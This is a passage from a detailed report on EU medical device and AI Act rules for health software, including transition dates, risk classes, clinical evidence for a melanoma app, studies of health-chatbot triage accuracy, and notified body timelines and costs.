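| Devices and other products under Article 6(1) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Some summaries wrongly give 2 August 2026 as the original date for devices too, which would make the delay two years. The preamble to the Omnibus may have caused this error, since it gives that date for the high-risk duties in general before mentioning that the original dates differed. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendment, gives the two delays correctly. MDCG 2025-6 gives the 2027 date because it predates the Omnibus.

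The common description of some systems as "stand-alone" is also confusing for medical software. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* gives December 2027 as the date for "stand-alone" systems and August 2028 for those embedded in products. The melanoma software is stand-alone in the ordinary sense, since it is not part of any machine, but its date is August 2028 because it is itself a device.

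The Omnibus settles which assessment procedure applies to an emergency triage system that is both a device and a listed use, but it doesn't settle which date applies. The MDCG wrote in 2025 that Annex I alone should prevail when both annexes apply, which supports the later date. However, it was answering a question about assessment procedures, and its guidance isn't binding. A cautious provider would prepare for the earlier date, December 2027.

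### Products already on the market

The high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Under the MDCG's 2025 guidance, each individual unit had to be on the market before that date, so a company could not have kept selling new units of an old model without complying.

The European Union took a more generous approach in the preamble to the Omnibus. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the date, it can keep selling other units of that model as long as the design stays the same. A manufacturer that supplies the melanoma software to one clinic in July 2028 could therefore offer the same version to hundreds of others later without meeting the high-risk duties, though it would still have to comply with the MDR.

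This avoids a sudden withdrawal of useful products, but it also rewards companies for leaving their software unchanged. Suppose two companies sell software with a sensitivity of 52% for patients with dark skin. If one redesigns its model after August 2028 to correct the problem, and the change is significant, it must comply with all the high-risk duties, while the other remains exempt if it does nothing.

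Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. This could limit the exemption considerably if public hospitals count as public authorities. The Act does not define "public authorities", and its article on fundamental rights assessments refers instead to "bodies governed by public law", a phrase that fits public hospitals better. This difference suggests that not all public hospitals may fall under the 2030 deadline.

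### Guidance and harmonised standards

The European Commission had to publish guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026, but its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May, before Parliament and the Council had formally adopted the new definition of a safety component. Further guidelines are due by 1 August 2027 on how to combine the AI Act's requirements with those of product law.

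Manufacturers also need harmonised standards, which are technical documents from the European standards organisations. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A standard on data and bias could explain how to decide whether 50 melanomas from patients with dark skin are enough. The MDCG reported in 2025 that a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC was working on such a standard.

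The standards were still late in July 2026, and lawmakers gave this as one of the main reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to request more standards or similar documents that help companies comply with the AI Act and product law together. But the new starting dates are fixed, even if this work is late. If the standards are not ready by August 2028, manufacturers will have to choose their own methods and convince a notified body that these are sufficient.

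## Health software that escapes independent review

Together, medical device law and the AI Act divide health software into roughly the two levels proposed in the 2020 White Paper. Some software must pass independent review and meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, while the rest is exempt from both. The table applies the current rules to six products.

| Product | Medical device? | Notified body review? | High-risk AI? |
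|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital appointment scheduler | No | No | No, unless it triages emergency patients |
| Sleep coach for general well-being | No | No | No |
| General-purpose chatbot | No, if its maker states no medical purpose | No | No |
| Symptom checker for the public | Yes | Yes, class IIa or higher | Yes |
| Melanoma app for phones | Yes | Yes, probably class III | Yes |
| Stroke detector for hospital scans | Yes | Yes, class III in the MDCG's guidance | Yes |

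A scheduler can delay a cancer appointment, a sleep coach can reassure a user who has sleep apnoea, and a chatbot can tell a person with chest pain to rest. These three products escape independent review because they are not medical devices. Very little software escapes review by being in class I, because the current Rule 11 puts almost all medical device software in a higher class.

Some older symptom checkers are an exception. A company that self-declared its product as class I under the old directives before 26 May 2021 can keep selling it until the end of 2028 without an MDR certificate, but only if it signed an agreement with a notified body by September 2024 and does not change the design significantly.

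### Two checks lost at once

The AI Act uses device law to decide which medical devices count as high-risk. A manufacturer that places its software in class I can therefore sell it without an independent review of the technical file, and the high-risk duties on training data, logging and human oversight don't apply. Hospitals that use the software are also exempt from the duties for users of high-risk AI, and Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* points out that device law has no comparable duties to replace them.

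Notified body review and the AI Act's data rules deal with different problems, so a product might need one without the other. A hypothetical app might grade eczema from photographs and suggest when to use more moisturiser. One wrong answer does little harm, which is a reason not to require review by a notified body. But redness is harder to see on dark skin, and if the developers trained the model mostly on light skin, the app may repeatedly underrate eczema in patients with dark skin. The AI Act's data rules address this problem, but they would not apply if the app did not need a notified body's review.

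Annex III limits the effect somewhat, because its list of uses applies regardless of device class. It includes AI that infers emotions from biometric data, so a well-being app that reads a user's mood from their voice can be high-risk even if it isn't a medical device.

### What a change to Rule 11 would do

The eczema app is in class IIa under the current Rule 11 because it provides information for treatment decisions. The table shows what would happen if the pending revision moved the app to class I, assuming that devices stay in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I.

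| | Class IIa | Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Check before sale | Notified body | Manufacturer alone |
| AI Act duties from August 2028 | All the high-risk duties | None of the high-risk duties |
| A clinic that uses the app | Must assign oversight, monitor the app and keep logs | Must support its staff's AI literacy |
| Authorities' powers after sale | Inspect, restrict, recall | The same |

Lawyers disagree about how many products would move to lower classes, as do deGrandson and COCIR. Baker McKenzie (2025) lists software among the products that would move down, while Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* expects almost all medical device software to stay in class IIa or above. The answer affects more than the cost of certification, because the revision could also reduce the number of AI devices that count as high-risk, as deGrandson notes.

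Symptom checkers would be the most difficult case. Under the proposed rule, a product's class depends on how serious the patient's situation is, and a company could describe its product as a guide to coughs and sore throats, which sounds non-serious. But some people with a cough have pneumonia, and they consult the app because they can't tell. A notified body could challenge the description, but a company that puts its product in class I doesn't have to submit it to one. An authority that noticed the product might correct its class after it went on sale.

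### The laws that still apply

Products below the line remain subject to several other laws.

| Law | What it covers here | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| MDR | Class I devices | A technical file, clinical evaluation, registration and post-market surveillance |
| AI Act, Article 50 | AI systems that interact with people | Notice that the user is dealing with AI, unless this is obvious |
| General Data Protection Regulation | Products that use personal data | A legal ground, such as explicit consent, for using health data |
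| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Anything companies offer to consumers | No misleading claims, and no false claims to cure illness |
| General Product Safety Regulation | Consumer products, where no more specific law covers the risk | Safe products and an internal risk analysis |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 | Compensation for harm from defects, without proof of negligence |

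Companies that provide the models behind general chatbots also have duties under the AI Act, such as documenting the model and, for the most capable models, assessing systemic risks. But none of these laws requires independent testing of health advice before the public relies on it. An app can handle personal data properly and still tell someone with appendicitis to delay seeking care. The General Product Safety Regulation may not help much either, because its definition of a product does not mention software and it is unclear whether it covers stand-alone apps.

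The revised Product Liability Directive goes further than the 1985 law it replaces. It expressly treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. An injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court must presume a defect unless the company rebuts the presumption. This helps the user of a class I device whose maker never did a proper clinical evaluation, but it helps users of general chatbots less because fewer such rules apply to chatbots.

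A chatbot company might also argue that its product only supplied information. In *Krone* (2021), the Court of Justice held that a newspaper containing a wrong health tip was not a defective product. A reader had followed its advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. The preamble to the new directive also states that information is not a product. A claimant could reply that software which generates dangerous answers is itself defective. This seems the better argument, since a newspaper only prints what someone has written. The Court has not yet decided the point because the directive is too new.

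### Skin-cancer apps before the MDR

Phone apps that assess moles show what self-declaration used to allow. Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults*, searched for studies that compared such apps with a pathologist's diagnosis, follow-up of the patient or an expert's opinion, and found nine, most of them small and poorly designed. Two apps, SkinVision and skinScan, were on sale in Europe with a CE marking. The directive then in force put such apps in class I, so their makers could affix the marking without involving a notified body. No published, peer-reviewed study had tested skinScan.

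SkinVision's best result for detecting malignant or premalignant lesions was a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 78%. The sensitivity was based on only 35 such lesions, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 92%. An earlier version had flagged just 26% of the same lesions as high-risk. Clinicians or researchers usually took the photographs in the studies, which made conditions easier than at home. Even so, the app could not assess 90 of the 199 images in one study.

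Freeman and colleagues concluded that the CE marking process did not adequately protect the public. Their review supports this only with respect to the evidence behind the apps, since one product reached the market with no published test. It did not compare self-declared apps with apps examined by a notified body, so it cannot show how much outside review would have improved them. A later study put SkinVision's sensitivity at 95%, though Freeman and colleagues thought the choice of lesions had probably biased the result.

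### Tests of health chatbots

Today the line runs mainly between dedicated medical tools and general chatbots, though people also ask chatbots whether they need a doctor. ChatGPT Health, whose disclaimer says it is not for diagnosis or treatment, is close to that line. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it with 60 written cases, made from two versions of 30 scenarios. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added test results or other findings. They ran each case 16 times with different details, such as the patient's race or a relative who played down the symptoms, and asked for one of four levels of urgency. The table covers the 30 cases for which doctors agreed on a single correct level.

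| Correct advice | Answers | Correct | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | Too urgent |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | Not urgent enough |

The headline figure was that ChatGPT Health underestimated 52% of emergencies, or 33 of 64 answers. Those answers came from only two scenarios, an asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In another 128 answers on stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, the system missed no emergency. The study is therefore good evidence that ChatGPT Health could miss emergencies that depend on how a condition develops, but not that it misses half of all emergencies.

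The errors in lower-risk cases were milder than some reports suggested. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) reported that the tool wrongly told 64.8% of people in these cases to seek immediate care. In the study itself, most of these answers recommended an ordinary appointment, and none sent the patient to an emergency department.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found a different kind of failure in cases about suicidal thoughts. For one patient, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 answers when the case description contained only symptoms and history. It appeared in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on the danger.

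*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the emergency result came from the test itself. The researchers gave the same 60 cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but did not test ChatGPT Health. They compared the original prompt, which required a letter from A to D and did not let the model ask the patient questions, with messages written in a patient's own style.

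| Format | Answers within the accepted range, all cases | Emergencies underestimated |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer as a letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient-style message, answer as a letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient-style message, answer in free text | 78.7% | 50% |

The 50% is less alarming than it looks because every one of those free-text answers recommended care on the same day. The scale had no same-day level, so the scorers put the answers under "within 24–48 hours". Many answers also made the urgency depend on something for the patient to check, which a single-message test can't score. In a separate experiment on an asthma case, the format had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 answers when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely.

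The experiments make the 52% figure an unreliable measure of danger, but they do not show that the products are safe. Under the original prompt, all the errors on emergencies still concerned one asthma case. A regulator would have to standardize the wording of the questions, the form of the answers and the scoring before setting a pass mark for chatbots.

Real users add further errors. In the randomised study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in one of ten medical situations. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose among five responses, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used chatbots based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ respectively, and a control group used any method it liked, mostly internet searches.

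On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People who used them named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in less than 44.2%. They were worse than the control group at naming a condition and no better at choosing a response. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that the first message left out important information in 16. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but a chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

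These models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The study still matters for regulation because neither examination questions nor simulated patients predicted how real people would fare. A company could therefore test its model thoroughly without users and miss the problem. The comparison with the control group also showed that the chatbots did not lead people to choose worse care than they would have chosen with a search engine.

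Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 45 real cases from an online forum to 22 OpenAI models, ten times each, and asked whether the person needed emergency care, ordinary care or no care. The best model was right 74% of the time and the worst 44%, and newer models were not better on average. Most errors were too cautious, including 216 of the 217 made by the reasoning version of GPT-5.2. But the set contained only two emergencies, which are rare in such forums, so the results show little about the most dangerous mistakes.

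Kopka and colleagues also summarise earlier research on symptom checkers that do not use language models. Some were nearly as accurate as medical professionals, while others did worse than chance. The law covers these products despite their very uneven quality, while leaving out chatbots that make triage errors. None of these studies compared certified symptom checkers with general chatbots on the same cases, so they do not show whether the products the law covers are safer than those it leaves out.

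### Cost, access and scale

The first argument for light regulation is the cost of certification. According to the European Commission, about 90% of companies in the device industry are small or medium-sized, and many of them struggle to pay for certification. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that an official evaluation found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices. According to deGrandson, developers avoid the EU and launch in the United States and the UK first. If a useful app never reaches European patients, safety statistics don't record their loss.

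Many of these products also pose a modest risk to each user. When a chatbot is too cautious, the usual harm is an unnecessary appointment, and someone who can't use an app will often turn to a search engine, which no notified body has reviewed either.

These are good reasons to make review cheaper for simple tools, but they don't explain why the law exempts general chatbots. If a review cost €200,000, a start-up whose symptom checker has 5,000 customers would have to recover €40 from each, while a company with 40 million users would need half a cent from each. Under the current rules, the start-up needs the review because it states what its product is for, while the large company can avoid it with a general description and a disclaimer.

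A modest risk to each user can also add up across many users. Digital Health cites an OpenAI figure of around 40 million US adults using ChatGPT Health for health advice each day. The figure more likely describes ChatGPT as a whole, since *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds* describes a rollout of ChatGPT Health to a small group of early users. Even so, if one in a million of those 40 million people stayed at home with an emergency because of the advice, there would be 40 such cases a day. Device law assigns classes by the possible harm to a patient and does not directly consider the number of users.

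A professional usually does not see the advice from consumer health software before the user acts on it. A radiologist may notice that a stroke detector has missed a clot, but a person at home has only their own judgement. Bean and colleagues found that people often did not adopt a chatbot's correct suggestions and were not much better at discarding its wrong ones. The absence of outside review is therefore harder to justify for consumer products than for software that assists a specialist, although specialists also make mistakes when they rely on software.

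### Proposed remedies

Graded duties would remove the double effect. Lawmakers could keep some AI Act duties for class I software, such as the search for bias in training data, and let manufacturers assess their own compliance. The Act already works this way for most of the uses in Annex III. A new entry there for health advice to the public would also cover general chatbots, if lawmakers defined it by what the software does instead of the provider's stated purpose. This would probably require a new law, because the Commission can add uses only within the areas Annex III already lists, and general health advice is not one of them.

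Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest safety evaluation before release, similar to that for medical devices, and at a minimum an external test on emergencies. Bean and colleagues recommend tests with a diverse group of real users. Both kinds of test would be a more direct measure of danger than a company's description of its product. But a general model changes often, and a full trial for each version would be slow. Testing every version on a short standard set of emergencies, and running user studies only after major changes, would be more practical, though developers might train their models to pass a set that never changed.

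Existing registers and labels cover only some health software. Manufacturers must register class I devices in EUDAMED, but makers of products outside device law don't have to register them, so authorities have no list of health apps marketed for well-being. OpenRegulatory, a company that sells compliance software, reports that under 2025 MDCG guidance, app makers should choose a separate "Medical Device" category in app stores. This could help users tell a device from a lifestyle app, but it would not show whether a notified body had reviewed the device. The European Health Data Space Regulation of 2025 will require a label on wellness apps whose makers claim they work with electronic health records. That label covers compatibility and security, so an app that carries it could still give poor advice.

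Random checks would cost honest companies less than certification. Under Article 93 of the MDR, national authorities can already review documents, test samples and inspect manufacturers without notice. If they tested a random 5% of class I apps each year, each app would have about a 23% chance of being tested within five years, which might deter careless companies if penalties were high enough. Authorities would need staff who can test AI, and access to the exact version that consumers use. They could use this power on a general chatbot only after establishing that it was a medical device.

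## Assembling the evidence and passing the notified body's assessment

A company can't sell software in class IIa or above in the EU until a notified body has issued a certificate. The company does most of the work before it applies, because the notified body mainly checks procedures, documents and test results that the company has already produced.

### The route from design to registration

The table gives the usual order under the MDR, although manufacturers work on several steps at once.

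| Step | What happens | Main standard or legal text |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management system | The manufacturer sets procedures for design, suppliers, complaints and corrections | ISO 13485 |
| Risk management | It lists hazards, estimates how likely and severe they are, and reduces them | ISO 14971 |
| Software life cycle | It documents requirements, design, tests, known faults and maintenance | IEC 62304 |
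| Usability | It tests whether the intended users can use the software safely | IEC 62366-1 |
| Clinical evaluation | It plans, collects and assesses clinical data | MDR Article 61 and Annex XIV; ISO 14155 for clinical investigations |
| Technical file | It compiles the evidence that the device meets each requirement | MDR Annexes II and III |
| Audit and file review | The notified body inspects the company and reads the file | MDR Annex IX |
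| Certificate | The notified body certifies the quality system and, in class III, also the device | MDR Article 56 |
| Declaration and CE marking | The manufacturer declares conformity and affixes the mark | MDR Annexes IV and V |
| Registration | The manufacturer enters itself and the device in EUDAMED | MDR Articles 29 and 31 |

The standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer that uses other methods has to convince the notified body that they meet the legal requirements equally well.

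For the melanoma software, the risk file would include missed melanomas, unnecessary operations and photographs too blurred to assess. The MDR requires manufacturers to reduce risks through design before they rely on warnings. Designing the software to reject blurred photographs is therefore better than instructing users to take sharp ones.

IEC 62304 has its own three safety classes, from A, where a fault can't injure anyone, to C, where it could cause serious injury or death. Higher classes require more documentation. The standard first appeared in 2006, when programmers wrote most medical software by hand, so makers of learned models also need records of the training data, the training runs and the choice of threshold. The AI Act will make some of these records compulsory for high-risk systems.

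Registration in EUDAMED was voluntary until 28 May 2026, which may also explain why COCIR found only three class III software products there in April.

### The three parts of clinical evidence

The MDCG's *Guidance on Clinical Evaluation (MDR) / Performance Evaluation (IVDR) of Medical Device Software* (2020) divides the clinical evidence for software into three parts.

| Part | Question | Evidence for the melanoma software |
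|---|---|---|
| Valid clinical association | Does the output have a sound scientific link to the condition? | Research that links the visible features of a lesion to melanoma |
| Technical performance | Does the software reliably produce the right output from its input? | Tests with each supported camera, with poor lighting and with repeated photographs |
| Clinical performance | Does the output serve its medical purpose with the intended patients and users? | Sensitivity and specificity among the people who will use it, and a usability test |

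A product can pass one part of the clinical evaluation and fail another. Software might measure the width of a mole perfectly, which is good technical performance, but width alone is a poor guide to cancer. The link between what the software measures and the disease is harder to establish for a learned model because nobody chose the features it uses. If the link isn't obvious, the MDCG allows manufacturers to support it with data on clinical performance.

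Each claim needs its own evidence. In one of the MDCG's examples, an app uses a phone's motion sensor and microphone to assess sleep. The manufacturer also claims that the app predicts whether a breathing mask will help patients with sleep apnoea. Published research supports a link between the measurements and sleep quality, but not between sleep quality and the mask's success, so the manufacturer has to produce new data for that claim.

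For diagnostic software, the MDCG accepts accurate medical information as a benefit in itself, since patient outcomes also depend on later tests and treatment. Manufacturers therefore don't have to show that patients live longer, which keeps studies to a manageable size. But the rule also allows software to be certified without anyone knowing whether doctors make better decisions with it.

### Retrospective tests, reader studies and prospective trials

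In a retrospective test, the company runs the software on stored images from patients whose diagnosis is known. It can collect images of hundreds of rare cancers this way in a few weeks, and the test puts no patient at risk. The test measures the accuracy of the software alone on those images. But stored collections are often skewed. A pathologist examines only the lesions that a doctor decided to remove, so a collection based on pathology reports leaves out melanomas that no doctor suspected.

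A reader study measures how doctors perform with and without the software. For example, 20 dermatologists might assess 200 photographs without the software and again with it some weeks later. If their average sensitivity rose from 80% to 86% while their specificity fell from 75% to 70%, the software would have helped them find more cancers but also led to more unnecessary removals. The study can show this trade-off, but the doctors know that no patient depends on their answers, and they usually see far more cancers than in an ordinary clinic.

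A prospective study recruits patients before anyone knows their diagnosis and takes their photographs under normal conditions. This shows how often images are unusable and how accurate the software is in practice. To find out whether the software improves care, researchers also need a comparison group. In a randomised trial, they randomly assign which patients or clinics get the software, so a later difference in cancers found or operations performed is probably due to it. Such trials are expensive, and the company may have replaced the tested version by the time the results appear.

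The MDCG writes that a prospective study may be necessary if software predicts a patient's future state, or if its output affects outcomes or decisions about care. Read literally, this covers nearly all diagnostic software, but the examples in the same document are less demanding. For the sleep app, which predicts the success of a treatment, a retrospective study is enough. For software that finds aneurysms and fractures on CT scans, a usability assessment can be enough alongside the other two parts of the evidence, and a prospective study is needed only if existing data don't cover the variety of scans.

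The notified body therefore has considerable discretion. A large retrospective test and a reader study could reasonably be enough for the dermatologists' version of the melanoma software, because a doctor also examines the lesion. Stored clinic images are much weaker evidence for the phone version, whose users take their own photographs and may not see a doctor if the software estimates a low risk. That version needs a prospective study with members of the public.

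### How prevalence changes the meaning of an alarm

Suppose the melanoma software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%, and 10,000 people each use it on one lesion. The share of alarms that are correct depends on the prevalence, meaning the share of these people who have melanoma, as in the earlier comparison of dermatologists' patients with the public.

| | Prevalence 1% | Prevalence 10% |
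|---|---|---|
| People with melanoma | 100 | 1,000 |
| Melanomas flagged | 90 | 900 |
| Melanomas missed | 10 | 100 |
| False alarms | 1,485 | 1,350 |
| Alarms that are right | 90 of 1,575, about 6% | 900 of 2,250, or 40% |

The last row is the positive predictive value, which can be far higher in a test than in use. If a company tested the software on 400 melanomas and 400 harmless lesions, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 360 correct alarms and 60 false ones. The company could truthfully report that 86% of alarms were right, but the figure would be much lower for an app used by the public, where perhaps one user in a hundred has melanoma.

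### How many cases a study needs

A measured sensitivity is an estimate, and its precision depends on the number of melanomas in the test. The usual approximation for the 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the measured sensitivity and n is the number of melanomas. With a sensitivity of 90% and 100 melanomas, the margin is about 6 percentage points, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 96%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, so 400 melanomas would bring it to about 3 points. Adding thousands of harmless moles narrows the margin for specificity but not for sensitivity. Several photographs of the same melanoma shouldn't count as separate cases, because the software will tend to get all of them right or all of them wrong.

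Companies prefer stored images because a prospective study has to recruit about 40,000 people to find 400 melanomas if the prevalence is 1%, and about 4,000 if it is 10%.

Subgroups need their own figures because an average can hide a failure, and each figure has its own margin of error. In the earlier example, the 52% sensitivity for patients with dark skin came from only 50 melanomas. Its margin is about 14 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 66%. The margin around the 92% for patients with light skin is only about 2 points. Fifty cases are therefore enough to show that the software works worse on dark skin, but too few to measure precisely how much worse.

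A useful estimate for the smaller group can require a very large study. If only 5% of melanomas occur in patients with dark skin, a study that enrols patients consecutively needs 2,000 melanomas to include 100 from that group. If 1% of participants have melanoma, the study needs 200,000 participants. It is much cheaper to collect extra cases from clinics that treat many patients with dark skin and to report their results separately.

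### Common failures in the evidence

Test data can leak into training if developers split their photographs at random, because one picture of a lesion may end up in the training set and another in the test set. Suppose half of 400 test melanomas have leaked. The model might find 198 of those 200, because it has in effect seen them before, but only 162 of the 200 new ones. The reported sensitivity would be 90%, while the sensitivity for new patients is 81%. Developers can prevent this by splitting the data by patient or, better, by hospital. Choosing the threshold on the test set, or testing 20 versions and reporting the best, causes a similar error.

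The test population may also differ from the intended one. Images from a specialist clinic tend to show advanced melanomas and to be taken with good cameras. Dropping unusable images inflates the result too. If the phone version can't read 20 of 100 melanoma photographs and finds 72 of the other 80, the company could report 90%, although the app found only 72% of all the melanomas photographed.

Other companies claim more than they have studied. A test on photographs taken by dermatologists doesn't support a claim about home use, and a test on melanoma doesn't support a claim to detect "skin cancer", which includes more common tumours. A claim that the software reduces unnecessary operations needs data on what doctors did with its results. A notified body can ask for another study or certify a narrower intended purpose. Narrowing the purpose is often quicker, but it protects patients only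 if clinics keep to it.

### Published evidence behind CE-marked products

Outsiders can rarely read the clinical evidence in a technical file, so researchers have counted published papers instead. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, searched for peer-reviewed studies of 100 CE-marked products that analyse medical images. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, repeated the search for 173 products on the market in March 2023.

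Both teams graded studies on six levels. Levels 1 and 2 cover technical feasibility and the accuracy of the software alone. Level 3 covers the software's effect on doctors' diagnoses, level 4 its effect on treatment decisions, level 5 its effect on patients' health, and level 6 its costs and benefits to society.

| | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 100 | 173 |
| Products with any peer-reviewed paper | 36% | 66% |
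| Products with evidence at level 3 or above | 18% | 31% |
| Papers found in each search | 237 | 421 |
| Papers with a prospective design | 19% | 16% |
| Papers independent of the vendor | 49% | 45% |
| Papers with data from several centres | 30% | 41% |
| Papers with data from several makes of scanner | 25% | 34% |
| Papers with data from several countries | 15% | 11% |

More products now have published evidence, but the typical study has improved only in some respects. Papers more often used data from several centres and several makes of scanner, and these increases were statistically significant. Prospective designs, independence from the vendor and data from several countries became less common, though not to a statistically significant degree. The two reviews also give different counts of how many of the 237 papers in the 2020 set reached level 3 or above. Van Leeuwen and colleagues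 counted 64 (27%), while Antonissen and colleagues give 53 (22%). The share in 2023 was 24%, so whether it rose or fell depends on which count is right.

Among the 85 products in both reviews, the share with a published paper rose from 39% to 81%. Much of the evidence therefore appeared after the products were on sale to hospitals.

A company with no published paper may still have shown a notified body an unpublished study. In 2020, however, 32 of the 100 products were in class I under the old directives, so no notified body had to check their evidence. Van Leeuwen and colleagues also found similar products in different classes. The later review can't clearly show the MDR's effect, because the regulation's transitional periods allowed older products to stay on the market. New products fell from 44 in 2020 to 4 in 2022, which Antonissen and colleagues attribute to a saturated market and the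 stricter rules.

Reviews of narrower fields found similar gaps. *Commercially available artificial intelligence tools for fracture detection* covers 21 products, of which seven had independent, peer-reviewed publications. The review reports no evidence of better patient outcomes, although several studies compared doctors' diagnoses with and without the software. Only four of the articles (19%) reviewed in *The scientific evidence of commercial AI products for MRI acceleration* (2025) prospectively tested how the software affected diagnostic performance.

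Not every product needs a trial that measures patients' health. Van Leeuwen and colleagues argue that accuracy may be enough for a tool that takes measurements in place of a radiologist, and that further studies would mainly raise its price. This is persuasive for software that measures organ volume, but less so for software that changes who has an operation. Antonissen and colleagues cite two large studies of AI in breast cancer screening, MASAI and PRAIM, as signs of progress, but note that such prospective evidence is still concentrated in breast imaging.

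### How review deepens with the risk class

After the manufacturer and the notified body sign a contract, auditors examine whether staff follow the quality system, and other assessors read the technical file. People who took no part in this work review the findings before the notified body decides on certification. The device's class determines how many files the notified body reads. It also affects whether the manufacturer needs a clinical investigation and what the manufacturer must publish and report.

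| | Class IIa | Class IIb software | Class III software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read before certification | At least one per category of devices | At least one per group of similar devices | Every device |
| Clinical investigation | If the evidence requires it | If the evidence requires it | Yes, with exceptions |
| Public summary of safety and clinical performance | No | No | Yes |
| Periodic safety report | At least every two years | At least every year | At least every year |

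In all three classes, the notified body audits the company at least once a year and makes an unannounced visit at least every five years.

The exceptions for class III include some modified versions of devices that the same company already sells. The MDCG lists retrospective studies among clinical investigations, which could help makers of image-reading software. A notified body might disagree, since the MDR defines a clinical investigation as involving human subjects. Under the IVDR, manufacturers of devices in every class must carry out clinical performance studies unless they can justify relying on other data.

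The public summary matters because hospitals otherwise depend on what companies choose to publish. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* examined the public documentation of 14 class IIb products from 13 vendors and found that it lacked transparency. The MDR does not require any of these companies to publish a summary of its clinical evidence.

### Capacity, time and cost

In its December 2025 proposal, the European Commission counted 51 notified bodies under the MDR and 19 under the IVDR. The Austrian National Public Health Institute counted 52 and 19 at the end of that month. About 4,900 full-time-equivalent staff worked on conformity assessment, and 48 of the 52 bodies under the MDR accepted new clients. A software company still has to find a notified body whose designation covers its type of product.

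The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) asked notified bodies how long a new certificate takes once the contract is signed. The answers, from February 2026, cover all devices, not only software.

| Time to certificate | Quality system only | Quality system and product |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 2% of bodies | 0% |
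| 6–12 months | 30% | 8% |
| 13–18 months | 62% | 51% |
| 19–24 months | 2% | 31% |
| Over 24 months | 4% | 10% |

The first column generally applies to software in classes IIa and IIb, and the second to class III. Signing the contract took less than two months in 65% of cases.

Manufacturers cause part of the delay. Only 14 of the 52 notified bodies told the Austrian National Public Health Institute that more than half of the applications they received were complete. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, which summarises an earlier round of the survey, reports that on average the manufacturer accounts for 58% of the time and the notified body for 42%, which would be about seven and a half months of an 18-month procedure.

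By the end of February 2026, notified bodies had refused 989 of 31,902 applications under the MDR, or about 3%. The most common reasons were that the product fell outside the body's designation or that the application was incomplete. The low rate is weak evidence of leniency, because a manufacturer can correct its file, narrow its claims or withdraw before a refusal.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) sets maximum times for contracts signed from 25 February 2027:

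- 30 days to review the application and sign the contract;
- 120 days for the audit of the quality system;
- 90 days for the review of a technical file, normally in parallel with the audit;
- 20 days to decide and issue the certificate.

This adds up to 170 days if the audit and file review start together. But the notified body can stop the clock up to four times in each of these two phases while it waits for the manufacturer, and more often if it has to audit several sites. If a company needs six months to run a missing subgroup analysis, those six months are added to the 170 days.

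Costs are harder to compare. The European Commission found that quotations differed so much in form that manufacturers couldn't rely on them. Under the new rules, a quotation must include the estimated total and typical costs of later surveillance, and the notified body must explain any increase of more than 10% in advance. From 2028, each body must also publish its median total fees every year. Until then, estimates such as deGrandson's six-figure sum give only a rough idea, and the company must also pay for its own studies and staff.

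### What the device revision proposal would change

The European Commission wants to reduce these costs, partly by having notified bodies check less.

| | Current MDR | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| File review in classes IIa and IIb (except implants) | Representative files before certification, and further samples later | One representative file per category or group, and others only if experience after sale raises concerns |
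| Certificate | Valid for up to five years, then renewed | No fixed expiry, but periodic reviews in proportion to risk |
| Surveillance audits | At least every year | Every two years if there are no safety issues |
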